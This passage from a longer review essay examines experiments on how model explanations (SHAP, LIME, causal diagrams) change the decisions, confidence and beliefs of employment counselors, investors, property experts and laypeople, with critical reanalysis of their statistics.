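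To judge whether those overrides were good decisions, we would have to compare them with leaving the same ratings unchanged, but the published table omits the baseline needed for that comparison. The −15.6 figure instead compares candidates whose ratings counselors lowered with different candidates whose ratings they kept.

Suppose that when control counselors kept a high rating in cases without the degree, they were right 70% of the time. Their overrides in cases with the degree were then right 70 − 16.5 = 53.5% of the time. Keeping those ratings would have been right 46.5% of the time, so overriding improved accuracy. If the baseline was 60% instead of 70%, the overrides were right only 43.5% of the time, and the counselors should have kept the ratings. Overriding and keeping the ratings are equally accurate at a baseline of 66.5%.

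With a baseline of 70%, overrides at the treated centers would have been right only 34.3% of the time, so showing the degree would have turned useful overrides into harmful ones. With a baseline of 60%, showing the degree would have made poor overrides worse. The overrides in cases without the degree were bad decisions under either assumption.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that prior beliefs can contain information the algorithm lacks, though they don't connect this with the better overrides at their own control centers. Studies of other employment services have found signs of such information. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) report in *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* that counselors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information about job seekers' prospects. Before seeing an algorithm's prediction, caseworkers in the Swiss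 canton of Fribourg predicted how long each job seeker would be unemployed. Arni and Körtner (2026) report in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* that the caseworkers' predictions explained 3.3% of the variation in actual durations, compared with less than 1% for the algorithm's.

Rambjer estimates that only 20% of Swedish caseworkers did better than the algorithm at directing support to the people most at risk. The algorithm was itself weak, with an accuracy of 68% compared with 57% for random classification.

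None of these studies covers beliefs about degrees. But a counselor could be wrong about graduates in general and still recognize which graduates will find work, perhaps from signs in the interview. Seeing a degree in the file may prompt the counselor to look for those signs. If so, correcting the general belief could also end this useful habit.

### What happened to confidence

Counselors rated their confidence in every final decision, and the disputed feature also affected those ratings. When the counselor kept the high rating, showing the degree was associated with 0.171 points more confidence on the five-point scale, beyond any effect of explanations in general. When the counselor lowered it, showing the degree was associated with 0.160 points less confidence (0.171 − 0.331 = −0.160). Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation reduced confusion for counselors who agreed with the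 model and made the conflict more obvious to those who did not.

At the control centers, where counselors saw no explanation, those who lowered a rating were usually less confident than those who kept it, by 0.191 points. In cases where the panel would have shown the degree, those who lowered the rating were 0.158 points more confident. This is some of the better evidence that counselors held a belief about graduates, since it doesn't come from the overrides alone. At the treated centers, when the panel did show the degree, counselors who lowered the rating were instead 0.065 points less confident than those who kept it.

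The counselors who lowered ratings after seeing the degree were right less often and also felt less sure. The drop in confidence was small, however, at 0.16 on a scale of 1 to 5, and they still changed the ratings.

The 2022 paper examined confidence in the opposite case, when an explanation matches a counselor's beliefs. Wan and colleagues again used LASSO to find the "strong causes" in counselors' thinking. One list came from counselors' final ratings and had seven features, including age, a past contract ending and the social integration subsidy. Two more came from overrides, one for raising ratings and one for lowering them. The researchers then counted how many features on a list also appeared among the six in the explanation.

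For the list based on final ratings, their regression gives these average confidence scores:

| | No shared features | Four or more shared |
|---|---|---|
| Control centers | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Treated centers | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Difference | −0.25 | +0.03 |

The main result is the difference between the two differences, 0.284. Wan and colleagues describe it as a form of confirmation bias, in which an explanation makes people more confident because it matches what they already think. But most of the difference comes from the first column, where counselors who saw an explanation with none of the expected features were much less confident than those who saw no explanation. When four or more features matched, the explanation hardly changed confidence. The effect falls to 0.078 when the comparison group is widened to cases with at most one shared feature, and to 0.028 with at most two.

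This list of strong causes is also doubtful evidence of what counselors believed. Counselors gave their final ratings after seeing the model's and often kept the model's rating, so the list partly reflects the model. Five of its seven features are also among the nine that the later paper listed for the model itself. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they are measuring "algorithm + human" judgment, but they assume it is close to the counselors' own.

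The lists based on overrides avoid some of this problem. Counselors who raised a rating were 0.265 points more confident when the explanation included at least two of their strong causes than when it included none, again compared with the control centers. For those who lowered a rating, the figure was 0.099. But the count ignores plus and minus signs, so a feature could count as a match even when the explanation contradicted counselors' beliefs about its effect. For example, a college degree is on the list of reasons for lowering a rating, so an explanation that gave the degree as a reason for high risk counted as a match. The later paper treats the same display as a conflict and reports that it was associated with lower confidence in overrides. Both results can be true because the two analyses cover different sets of cases.

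The 2022 paper calls the extra confidence unwarranted, but it did not compare confidence with outcomes, so it could not show that counselors were more confident than they should have been.

### How much can six job centers prove?

Wan and colleagues report that chance alone would produce an effect as large as 10.4 points less than one time in a thousand. The paper mentions no adjustment for cases from the same center, so that calculation seems to treat the 5,728 cases as independent. But the researchers randomized centers, and there were only six.

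There are 20 ways to choose three centers out of six. Even if the three treated centers had the three worst results, random assignment alone would produce that pattern one time in 20, or one time in ten counting the equally extreme result in the other direction. A two-sided test based only on the random assignment therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however many candidates register at each center.

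Ordinary differences between centers could also widen the margin of error a good deal. Suppose that, even without explanations, the gap in accuracy between cases with and without the degree varied across centers with a standard deviation of five points. Comparing three centers with three others then adds a standard error of 5 × √(2/3), or about 4.1 points. Together with the reported 3.0, this makes

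√(4.1² + 3.0²) ≈ 5.1

The estimate would be about twice its standard error, but with six centers it would have to be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. The true variation between centers could be smaller or larger than five points, and the paper gives no results by center.

In the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues say technical limits prevented them from randomizing individual counselors. They found no significant difference between the two groups in age, education, tenure or gender, though the number of candidates per month did differ. They also ran a randomization test, but it drew from individual cases rather than centers. Their main argument is that differences between centers are unlikely to produce an effect that grows with the number of matching features. This argument is reasonable for the confidence results, but it doesn't apply to accuracy, because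 the later paper only compares showing the degree with not showing it.

The experiment also never varied the degree row by itself. At the treated centers, a counselor saw the degree whenever it was among the six most important features. Those cases may differ from the rest in many ways, such as the jobs people want or the other five features on the panel, and explanations of any kind may be less useful in them. A cleaner test would hide the degree row in a random half of those cases and leave everything else the same.

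Nor can the results confirm the paper's theory about attention, because the software recorded only decisions and confidence, not what counselors read.

The COVID-19 pandemic may also have affected the results. It reached Europe in the middle of the experiment, so everyone who registered during the experiment spent part of the following year in a pandemic labor market. Decisions on high ratings were about eight points more accurate in the first and second quarters of 2020 than in late 2019. This would be expected if more people than usual stayed out of work, because high ratings would then be right more often. Sensible overrides would also look like mistakes more often. The regressions adjust for the average change in each quarter, but not for the pandemic affecting some towns, or graduates in some towns, more than others.

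Finally, counselors can influence the outcome used to judge their predictions. In Fribourg, Arni and Körtner found that caseworkers who saw a prediction of short unemployment more often scheduled a second meeting within a month, and those job seekers then left unemployment faster. If a counselor at one of the treated centers in the Wan experiment lowered a graduate's rating and then offered less help, the graduate might have stayed unemployed as a result. The researchers would have counted the override as a bad prediction, even though the reduced help caused part of the harm.

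For these reasons, the 10.4 points are better evidence that showing a disputed feature can do harm than of how much harm it does. The analysis covers only one feature, one direction of disagreement and one kind of rating.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

There seems to be no published replication. Wan's list of papers includes later work on explanations in organizations, but no second field experiment with disputed features. There is little research on explanations in employment services. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the Swedish service's letters to job seekers, found few earlier analyses, among them the work of Zejnilović and colleagues.

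The study would be difficult to replicate at the Swedish service. Its software uses LIME to rank factors and shows caseworkers a list of ten. Letters to job seekers name the most important factors without saying whether each one counted for or against them, and caseworkers get similar information. Some caseworkers have said they can't tell what tipped a decision. A caseworker could see that education mattered and wrongly assume that the model treated a degree as an advantage.

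The Fribourg study is the closest comparable experiment, and its design avoids several of the problems above. Arni and Körtner analyzed 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers from October 2013 to February 2014. They asked caseworkers for their own prediction in days, then showed them the algorithm's prediction in a random half of each caseworker's cases. This recorded their prior beliefs and allowed comparisons between each caseworker's cases with and without the algorithm's prediction. The researchers also clustered standard errors by caseworker to account for similarities among the same person's cases.

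Caseworkers changed their beliefs only slightly more with the prediction than without it. The comparison is hard to interpret because caseworkers gave their second answer about three months after the first, when they had learned a lot from the job seekers themselves, and because only 37% of cases had both answers.

Behavior changed more clearly. The service wanted caseworkers to concentrate on people at risk of long unemployment, but they gave more attention to people with short predicted durations. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short duration, so agreement with the algorithm had a stronger effect than disagreement. Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers feared blame if someone with a favorable prediction stayed unemployed.

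The caseworkers in that study saw no features, so it can't show what effect a disputed feature has. When they disagreed with the algorithm about how long someone would be unemployed, they had no way of knowing the reason for its prediction. A much better test would combine this study's design with the panel from the Wan experiment. Researchers would ask each counselor about degrees beforehand, randomize the explanation for each case, and track both the rating and the help the candidate received.

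### What the researchers propose

Wan and colleagues conclude that displaying the model's reasons is not enough, and they name four things a better exchange would need. The first is for counselors to understand how the developers trained the model and why it might link a degree with higher risk. If a panel shows only "degree: raises risk", counselors have to guess whether the link reflects a comparison within age groups, a quirk of the records or a mistake.

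Reciprocity means that information should also flow from the counselor to the model. At the employment service, a counselor could reject a rating but couldn't tell the system that the degree was the reason. The developers had to work out afterward, from thousands of overrides, what the counselors disagreed with.

Wan and colleagues' third proposal, negotiability, depends on these two. Once each side's reasons are available, the counselor and the system could present evidence, look for biases and compare their confidence. Negotiability is the least developed of the four proposals, and Wan and colleagues don't describe software for it.

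The last is a shared reality. The counselors never found out whether their ratings had been right. Someone who had lowered hundreds of graduates' ratings over the years could not know how many of them were still looking for work twelve months later. Wan and colleagues want counselors to see where they and the model went wrong, so that the judgments of both can better match actual outcomes. The feedback would also have to include cases in which the counselor was right, or counselors would learn only to defer to the model.

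Wan and colleagues had suggested in the 2022 paper showing staff the features and outcomes of past cases to shape their beliefs. They also wanted organizations to train staff in how the algorithm generally works and where it fails, discourage them from reading explanations as causal, and audit the final decisions as well as the model. The experiment tested none of these ideas. The service could try the feedback on past cases first, since it already has the outcomes on file, although a counselor would have to wait a year to learn how each case turned out.

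## Do people change their beliefs when an explanation contradicts them?

Employment counselors who saw a college degree listed as a risk made worse decisions about high ratings, but nobody asked them afterward what they believed about degrees. They may have come to believe that a degree is a risk, kept their earlier belief, or given it no further thought. To find out, researchers need to record what people believe before and after they see an explanation.

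*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments, one with laypeople and one with real-estate professionals. In both, some participants worked alone, then with a model's help, then alone again. The last round tested whether anything they saw in the middle round still influenced them.

### Agreeable and competitive borrowers

The first experiment was an investment game with 607 players. Each player had 10 units of money and could keep them or invest them with a borrower. Players who invested ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if not. The borrowers were people from an earlier study who had already decided whether to repay.

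Players saw ten facts about each borrower, including scores for agreeableness, patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone, then twenty with a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, then decided alone again on the ten borrowers from the first round. In the middle round, about half the players also saw LIME explanations, with a green bar for each trait that counted toward repayment and a red bar for each trait that counted against it. In the supplement, *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, Bauer and colleagues say they chose traits they expected people to have no strong views about.

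Players turned out to have a favorite anyway. In the first round, agreeableness influenced their decisions more than any other trait, but LIME showed that it made almost no difference to the model's predictions. This was a disagreement about how much the trait matters, not about its direction, so it is a milder case than the dispute over degrees. On competitiveness and patience, the explanations agreed with what players already thought. The table shows how explanations changed the weight players gave each trait, beyond the effect of seeing the predictions:

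| Trait | What the bars showed | While explanations were on screen | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Almost no effect | −44.7% | No significant change |
| Competitiveness | Makes repayment less likely | +240.0% | +148.6% |
| Patience | Makes repayment more likely | +94.6% | +59.4% |

Players gave agreeableness much less weight while they could see the explanation bars, then went back to their old weighting. The changes in how they weighted competitiveness and patience partly lasted. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people keep what confirms their beliefs and drop what contradicts them.

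Alternatively, players may have remembered what was most visible, since competitiveness and patience had the longest bars and agreeableness had some of the shortest. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the traits with long bars were also the ones on which the model and the players agreed.

Explanations also made players' decisions less accurate:

| | Alone | With the model | Alone again |
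|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The loss came mainly from competitiveness, where the model and the players agreed, rather than from their disagreement over agreeableness. When the model predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, players who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players who saw only the prediction. These predictions were correct, so the players who saw explanations were right only in the 53.5% of cases where they followed the model.

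A long red bar next to the words "will repay" is easy to misuse. The bar shows that the borrower's competitiveness counted against repayment, but the prediction already includes that effect, so a player who decides not to invest because of the bar is counting competitiveness twice. Players who saw explanations gave the prediction itself 26.8% less weight than players who didn't, although the two groups expected it to be right about equally often (71.8% and 70.6% of the time).

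The size of the loss depends on an unusual feature of the game, which is that most borrowers repaid. The most competitive borrowers repaid 77.4% of the time and the others 79.8%, so a player who always invested would have been right in about 79% of cases, compared with only about 69% for the model. Anything that made players more cautious would therefore have made them less accurate, and the explanations made them more cautious. If most borrowers had kept the money, the same reaction to red bars might have helped.

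### What property experts believed before and after

In the investment game, Bauer and colleagues could only infer people's beliefs from their decisions. In their second experiment, they asked people to state their beliefs in euros. The 153 participants, who came from the German real-estate industry and had almost 14 years' experience on average, estimated apartments' listing prices per square meter. The apartments differed in only three features: whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green party.

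For each of four apartments, experts used sliders to show how much every feature added to or subtracted from the average price of €9,600, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they priced eight other apartments with no help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values in euros. Finally, they set the sliders again for the first four apartments.

Experts who saw both predictions and SHAP values moved the sliders by an average of €299 between the two occasions, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions and €166 for those who got no help. A prediction alone gave experts no way to tell which of their beliefs conflicted with the relations the model had learned.

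Bauer and colleagues describe the change with a simple formula for updating beliefs:

posterior = a × prior + (1 − a) × SHAP value

The researchers modeled an expert's final belief about a feature's worth (the posterior) as a weighted sum of the expert's initial belief (the prior) and the feature's SHAP value from the explanation. The weight on the prior is a, so an expert with an a of 1 ignores the explanation and one with an a of 0 adopts it completely. The researchers did not require the two weights to add up to one when estimating them from the data. Seeing explanations reduced the weight on the prior by 0.240 and increased the weight on the SHAP value by 0.249.

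They then looked only at experts who had seen explanations, and checked whether each SHAP value had the same sign as the expert's prior. About half did. They also separated beliefs that experts held with high confidence (4 or 5) from the rest:

| Weight on | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The prior belief | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| A SHAP value with the opposite sign | 0.344 | 0.145 |
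| A SHAP value with the same sign | 0.451 | 0.446 |

Suppose an expert believes that a balcony adds €500 per square meter, and the SHAP values show that it subtracts €600. Leaving out the adjustments for individual experts and apartments, the estimates predict these posteriors:

Low confidence: 0.483 × 500 + 0.344 × (−600) ≈ +35

High confidence: 0.496 × 500 + 0.145 × (−600) = +161

The unsure expert ends up thinking that a balcony makes almost no difference to the price, while the confident expert still thinks it adds a fair amount. Neither comes to believe that a balcony lowers the price, which is the relation the model learned. By these estimates, the SHAP value would have to be below about −€700 to change the sign of the unsure expert's belief, and below about −€1,700 to change the confident expert's.

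Experts who got no help also gave somewhat different answers the second time, so persuasion doesn't account for all of the change. Their priors had a weight of 0.782, which would have turned a belief of +€500 into about +€390. The explanation's own effect on the confident expert is therefore closer to the drop from €390 to €161 than to the drop from €500 to €161.

### Is this confirmation bias?

Across all beliefs, experts gave about 50% more weight to explanations that agreed with their priors than to those that contradicted them. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because, they argue, someone who updated beliefs by Bayes' rule would give both kinds of explanation the same weight.

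That argument holds only if the expert already knows how reliable the explanations are. Experts in this study received no feedback on whether the model was right, so they had to judge its reliability partly by whether it made sense to them. Judging it this way can produce the same pattern without any bias.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that the explanations are reliable, meaning that they always show the right direction, and a 30% chance that they are worthless, meaning that the direction is a coin flip. The expert is 90% sure that balconies raise prices. A reliable explanation would then have only a 10% chance of showing that they lower prices, whereas a worthless one would have a 50% chance. If the display does show a minus sign, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the explanations are reliable as

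(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 32%

The same calculation for an expert who is only 60% sure gives a very different result:

| How sure the expert is that balconies raise prices | Explanations reliable, after a plus sign | Explanations reliable, after a minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 65% |
| 90% | 81% | 32% |

The confident expert becomes much more skeptical after a disagreement, while the unsure expert treats agreement and disagreement almost alike. The data show a similar pattern, with confidence making little difference to the weight of agreeing explanations but reducing the weight of contradicting ones by more than half.

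Discounting the model is sensible only if the expert's confidence is justified. The experiment can't show whether it was, because the researchers had no separate measure of what a balcony is worth. A better test would first show experts how often the explanations were right. If they still discounted the ones that contradicted them, reasonable doubt about the model would no longer explain why. Bauer and colleagues suggest studying what happens when people get feedback.

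The evidence that confidence matters is also weaker than it looks in the table. The weights on contradicting explanations, 0.344 and 0.145, differ by about 2.3 standard errors if the two sets of beliefs are treated as independent. But the extra weight for agreement, 0.107 for unsure experts and 0.301 for confident ones, differs by only about 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. There were only 222 high-confidence beliefs. All the beliefs came from 59 people who each stated twelve, so the true margins of error may be wider.

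### Prices in a city the model had never seen

At the end of the second experiment, each expert priced one apartment in Chemnitz without help. Chemnitz is a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The model had not learned from Chemnitz listings, and Bauer and colleagues found that different features predicted prices there.

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had shown that a high share of Green voters added about €652 to the predicted price and a low share subtracted about €613. Experts who had seen those values applied the relation to Chemnitz:

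| Average estimate for Chemnitz | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help earlier | €4,752 | €5,231 | +€479 |
| Predictions earlier | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| Predictions and explanations earlier | €3,140 | €6,092 | +€2,952 |

The gap of almost €3,000 is more than twice as large as the SHAP values had shown for the other cities. Each expert priced only one apartment, so every average comes from a small group, and the effect for districts with many Green voters was only marginally significant. Still, the experts who had changed their beliefs about Green voters the most accounted for the overall result, as one would expect if they were carrying over what they had learned.

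The estimates weren't detectably less accurate than those of the other groups, but the experts had turned a description of one model's calculations into a general rule about property. A counselor who accepted "degree: raises risk" might do the same and start to think of graduates as hard to place, even at an office that had never used the model.

Research suggests that people often make such broad changes when they resolve contradictions. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave people everyday statements followed by a fact that didn't fit. Someone might read that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a certain person is worried, then learn that this person is concentrating well. They could resolve the contradiction by giving up either the general rule or the belief that the person is worried.

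In the first of three studies, 62 people explained such contradictions in their own words. Of the explanations the researchers could classify, 83% changed or rejected the rule, often by adding an exception, such as one for people who cope well with worry. In the second study, 60 people saw explanations of this kind, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and said how they would revise the statements. They changed the rule, or more than two statements at once, in 86% of cases.

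Vasileiou and colleagues count any change to a rule as larger than necessary, because a rule covers more cases than a single fact. But adding an exception can be a careful, specific correction, as when a counselor changes "graduates find work" to "graduates find work, except older ones." The third study is better evidence that people change too much, because it used statements about particular cases instead of rules. Two thirds of revisions still changed more statements than consistency required. In the simplest problems, where one change was enough, people made an average of 2.14 changes.

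These studies did not involve AI, and the researchers designed the problems so that people would accept the new fact. A person looking at a model's explanation can instead decide that the model is wrong.

### Doubting the model

Some users of a diabetes-risk tool changed their beliefs when an explanation contradicted them. For *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) interviewed 15 people as they tried a screen that showed a predicted risk and a waterfall chart of the factors behind it. Participants could change the age, weight and smoking status of an imaginary patient and see how the prediction responded.

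Participants trusted the tool less when the result was not what they expected. One participant expected a lower weight to reduce the risk, saw the risk rise instead, and said they would trust the tool more "if it did what I thought it was going to do". Another noticed that smoking had no effect and became less confident in the tool. A third wondered whether the odd result for weight was true and planned to look it up.

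The doubts about weight were reasonable. When someone changed the patient's weight, the tool did not adjust cholesterol or other related measurements, so it could give the model combinations that real patients rarely have. Ngai and colleagues warn that predictions for such cases may be unreliable. A participant who concluded from the screen that losing weight causes diabetes would have been worse off than one who distrusted it.

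The researchers did not measure whether anyone's beliefs about diabetes changed. The participants were mostly people with a technical background whom the researchers knew personally. The interviews suggest what people want when a model contradicts their beliefs. One participant asked for links to articles explaining why the bars moved as they did, and said explanations would increase their trust.

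### Does it help to state the causes outright?

A feature attribution doesn't show why a feature matters. A diagram with arrows between named causes might be easier for people to reconcile with what they know. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues tested this with everyday problems in *How causal information affects decisions* (2020). In the first, 1,718 people chose one piece of advice for a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The options were a walk every weekend, a healthy diet, less time with friends and less television. The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight change.

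Some participants saw only the question. Others also saw a short text about what affects body weight, or a diagram of the same information. The information followed standard health advice, but it made people's choices worse. Without it, 88.8% chose the diet, compared with 82.7% of those who saw the text and 80.1% of those who saw the diagram. Most of the people who chose wrongly because of it chose the weekend walk.

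Zheng and colleagues suspected that people had trouble combining the information with their own beliefs about weight. They therefore tried a problem about managing type 2 diabetes, which most participants had never had to do:

| | No causal information | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| No personal experience of diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Has type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |

The diagram clearly helped people without the disease. Among people with it, accuracy seemed to fall, but the groups were small: 8 of 13 answered correctly without the diagram and 5 of 10 with it. This fall was not statistically significant, and the difference in the diagram's effect between people with and without the disease was only marginally significant. In a later experiment with another diabetes question, everyone with type 2 diabetes who got no causal information answered correctly. That group was also tiny, and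 the result shows how unstable percentages from such small groups are.

The effects measured in larger groups are more reliable. When Zheng and colleagues repeated both problems with new participants, the diagram again reduced accuracy on the weight problem, from 89.1% to 77.4%, and increased accuracy on the diabetes problem among people without diabetes, from 66.9% to 86.6%. The share of people who felt very confident also fell on the weight problem, from 82.6% to 69.5%, and rose on the diabetes problem, from 41.7% to 68.8%.

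The result for retirement savings, another familiar subject, was similar to the result for weight. Accuracy was 70.3% without causal information and 58.0% with it. People did much better on invented problems about conveyor belts, robots and aliens, getting about 80% right from a text or diagram alone, so they could evidently read the diagrams.

### Conflicting beliefs or too much information?

People can make worse choices with information they agree with, as the players in the investment game did. In the weight problem, the information was ordinary health advice that few people would dispute, and Zheng and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed beforehand. These results therefore do not prove that causal information fails when it contradicts what people believe.

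The finance problem tested a related idea, that people who think they know a subject well have the most trouble using new information. Accuracy fell more among people who said they knew less about finance than others their age, from 80.6% without causal information to 58.6% with text and 51.6% with a diagram. Among those who said they knew more, it fell from 66.7% to 58.5% with text and 62.2% with a diagram. The differences between the groups were not significant, but they do not support the idea that overconfidence caused the drop in accuracy.

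The diagram also pointed to the answer more directly in the first diabetes problem than in the weight problem. The best answer to the diabetes problem combined two helpful actions, ordering a salad and going for a bike ride, and the diagram showed why both mattered. In the weight problem, people had to pick one action, and a reminder that several things affect weight may have made the weaker options look better.

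Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, varied the amount of information directly. Some participants saw a large diagram of a subject, others saw only the paths that led to the best answer, and others saw no diagram:

| Correct answers | No diagram | Large diagram | Only the relevant paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 68.3% | 68.1% | 84.1% |
| Twelve everyday subjects | 59.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% |
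| An invented alien dance contest | – | 62.6% | 81.4% |

On familiar subjects, the large diagrams were no better than no diagram, and the small ones helped a good deal. The alien contest is the most informative row because nobody has beliefs about which alien makes another dance faster, so the large diagram could not have contradicted any. It still led to more mistakes than the small one, so too much information can do harm even without contradicting a belief.

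In another experiment on the twelve everyday subjects, Kleinberg and Marsh colored the relevant paths orange and left the rest of the diagram visible. Accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 65.1% for the same diagrams without color and 65.8% for no diagram, so hiding the rest of the diagram wasn't necessary to improve accuracy. But highlighting made no significant difference on the alien questions.

A small diagram also persuades people when the choice it supports is doubtful. One question was about a man who wanted to lose weight, and the relevant causal path ran from food advertisements to diet to weight. Without a diagram, 96% of people advised him to add vegetables to his meals, and 1% advised him to skip TV commercials. With the small diagram, 44% chose skipping the commercials. Kleinberg and Marsh don't count either answer as wrong, since people often prefer to act on the first cause in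 a chain. But advertisements can only affect his weight here by changing what he eats, so adding vegetables is the surer option.

Someone also has to know which paths are relevant. Kleinberg and Marsh knew because they wrote the questions and decided on the best answers. At an employment service where counselors disagree with the model about how a degree affects unemployment, a designer who highlights the path from a degree to unemployment has already sided with the model. If the model is wrong, the highlighting will make its mistake more convincing.

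### Is a partial disagreement worse than a complete one?

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people how causal information compared with what they already thought, to find out whether a clash with their beliefs matters. Each person answered four questions, two about diabetes, one about weight and one about retirement savings. For each question, the researchers randomly gave them causal information as text, as a diagram or not at all. Causal information again led to worse choices. Without it, 61.6% of choices were correct, compared with 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram.

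The researchers sorted people's comments by how well the information matched their beliefs. In the text condition, people who reported a partial match tended to choose worse, and people who reported no match tended to choose better. With diagrams, neither a partial match nor the lack of one made a significant difference. The only people who did significantly better were those who said they knew little about the subject and so relied on the diagram alone.

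Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a text is hardest to deal with when it partly matches a person's beliefs, because the person has to work out which parts to keep. Someone who already agrees with the text has nothing to reconcile, and someone who rejects it completely can ignore it. This fits the overall averages, in which people who never saw the text did best, since people who ignored it would answer in much the same way.

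A partial match isn't the same as a conflict over one feature, though. Some people in this group agreed with everything shown, including the direction of each relation, but thought it left something out. One accepted that social pressure might lead students to drink more but pointed out that they could still say no. The "no match" group is closer to the counselors' disagreement about degrees, and it did better than others in the text condition.

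Kleinberg and colleagues set out to explore reasons, not to test a prediction, so their study does not establish that strong disagreement helps people decide. People described how well the text matched their beliefs after choosing their answers, so some may have reported disagreement because they had already decided to ignore the text. The study also did not measure whether people's earlier beliefs were correct, so "no match" would include both people who rejected good advice because of a false belief and people who rejected unhelpful advice because of a true one.

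The participants' reasons show how many assumptions of their own they added. Some rejected a healthy diet because they thought it was too hard to keep up, while others chose it because they thought it was easy. One thought that spreading savings over many products would increase the risk, because their prices change more often and would be harder to follow. Spreading savings usually reduces risk because the prices don't all fall together. An arrow in a diagram is unlikely to change that person's mind unless someone first finds out why they disagree. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) applies this idea by building explanations around the mistake a person is likely to make.

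### What people learn from wrong explanations

The risks discussed so far are that people learn too little from an explanation or apply it too widely. Another risk is that they learn from an explanation that is false. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 people who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants first read a description of each style and classified six buildings alone. They then classified twelve more under one of four conditions, with 40 people in each: no help, an AI's answer, the answer with a correct explanation, or the answer with an incorrect explanation. Finally, they classified another six buildings alone and described the three styles in their own words.

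The AI's answers were always correct, even when its explanations were not. The incorrect explanations referred to things visible in the picture but treated features of one style as signs of another.

The incorrect explanations led people to make worse decisions while the AI was helping them, although they could have got every building right by accepting its answers. People also did worse on their own afterward and described the styles less accurately. Checking only whether an AI's answers were correct would not have revealed this harm.

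*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) warns that studies of wrong explanations may measure changes in trust or reliance instead of understanding. This objection is fair for the middle stage's results, because people could reject the AI's answer when its reasons looked odd. It is less convincing for the last stage, where people had no AI to rely on. People's mistaken descriptions also suggest they had learned the wrong features.

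These participants started with far fewer relevant beliefs than the property experts. Most knew little about architecture, and what they did know came largely from descriptions they had read a few minutes earlier. The incorrect explanations contradicted those descriptions, and some participants evidently absorbed the errors even though they could reopen the descriptions while working with the AI. People new to a subject may therefore be the most easily influenced by a model's explanations, whether the model is right or wrong.

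Correct explanations may not help people learn as much as incorrect ones confuse them. In the image-classification study *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), explanations considerably improved people's performance while they worked with the AI but did not notably benefit their long-term learning. The explanations also made people more likely to repeat the AI's wrong answers.

None of this shows how long a changed belief lasts. Spitzer and colleagues' study took participants about 15 minutes, and the investment game took about 27. A counselor might see the same disputed feature hundreds of times over several years, as graduates come and go. Repetition could weaken a belief that survives a single session, or the counselor could learn to skip that feature's row.

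## When do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

Suppose a counselor correctly believes that a degree protects people from long-term unemployment, but the model learned the opposite from flawed records. An explanation that lists the degree as a risk factor exposes the model's mistake. The counselor still has to recognize the mistake and then work out whether it made this candidate's rating wrong.

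### Why the reader has to know something

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things that people may want to know about a case x: the true answer f(x), the model's answer g(x), and whether the model has made an error, z(x):

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), otherwise 0

Counselors mainly need f(x), which here is whether the candidate will stay out of work. Developers looking for faults need z(x).

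SHAP, LIME and similar methods compute an explanation from the model and the case, without using the true answer. A candidate with a high rating gets the same explanation whether they go on to find a job the following week or spend two years out of work. Chen, Feng and colleagues turn this observation into a proof. When people can't see the model's answer, an explanation can help them guess it. When they can see it, an explanation can't improve their judgment of the true answer, or of whether the model is wrong, unless they bring some knowledge of the task. Without such knowledge, people working with the model can't do better than the model alone.

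The researchers give the example of an alien who has to sort articles by topic without understanding any human language. An explanation highlights "basketball" in an article the model has classified as sports. The alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sports, but still can't tell whether the article is about sports. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker also gained nothing from explanations, because it already knew everything they could reveal. Explanations can only help people between these extremes, who have useful knowledge they wouldn't otherwise apply.

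Chen, Feng and colleagues describe two kinds of useful knowledge, which concern relevance (which features should matter) and mechanism (how they should matter). A reader may think that race should play no part in predicting whether someone will reoffend, which is an objection about relevance. A reader may also accept that education is relevant but object if the model raises its predicted risk as education increases, which is an objection about mechanism. The dispute over degrees is about mechanism, because the counselors and the model both give weight to a degree but in opposite directions. If a display listed features without signs, readers could still object to a feature's relevance, but they couldn't see this difference in direction.

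People can be confident that a model has made a mistake and be wrong. In one dataset of hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. The word may have been a real clue, though most readers would call it irrelevant. Paid writers had invented the fake reviews, all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighborhood.

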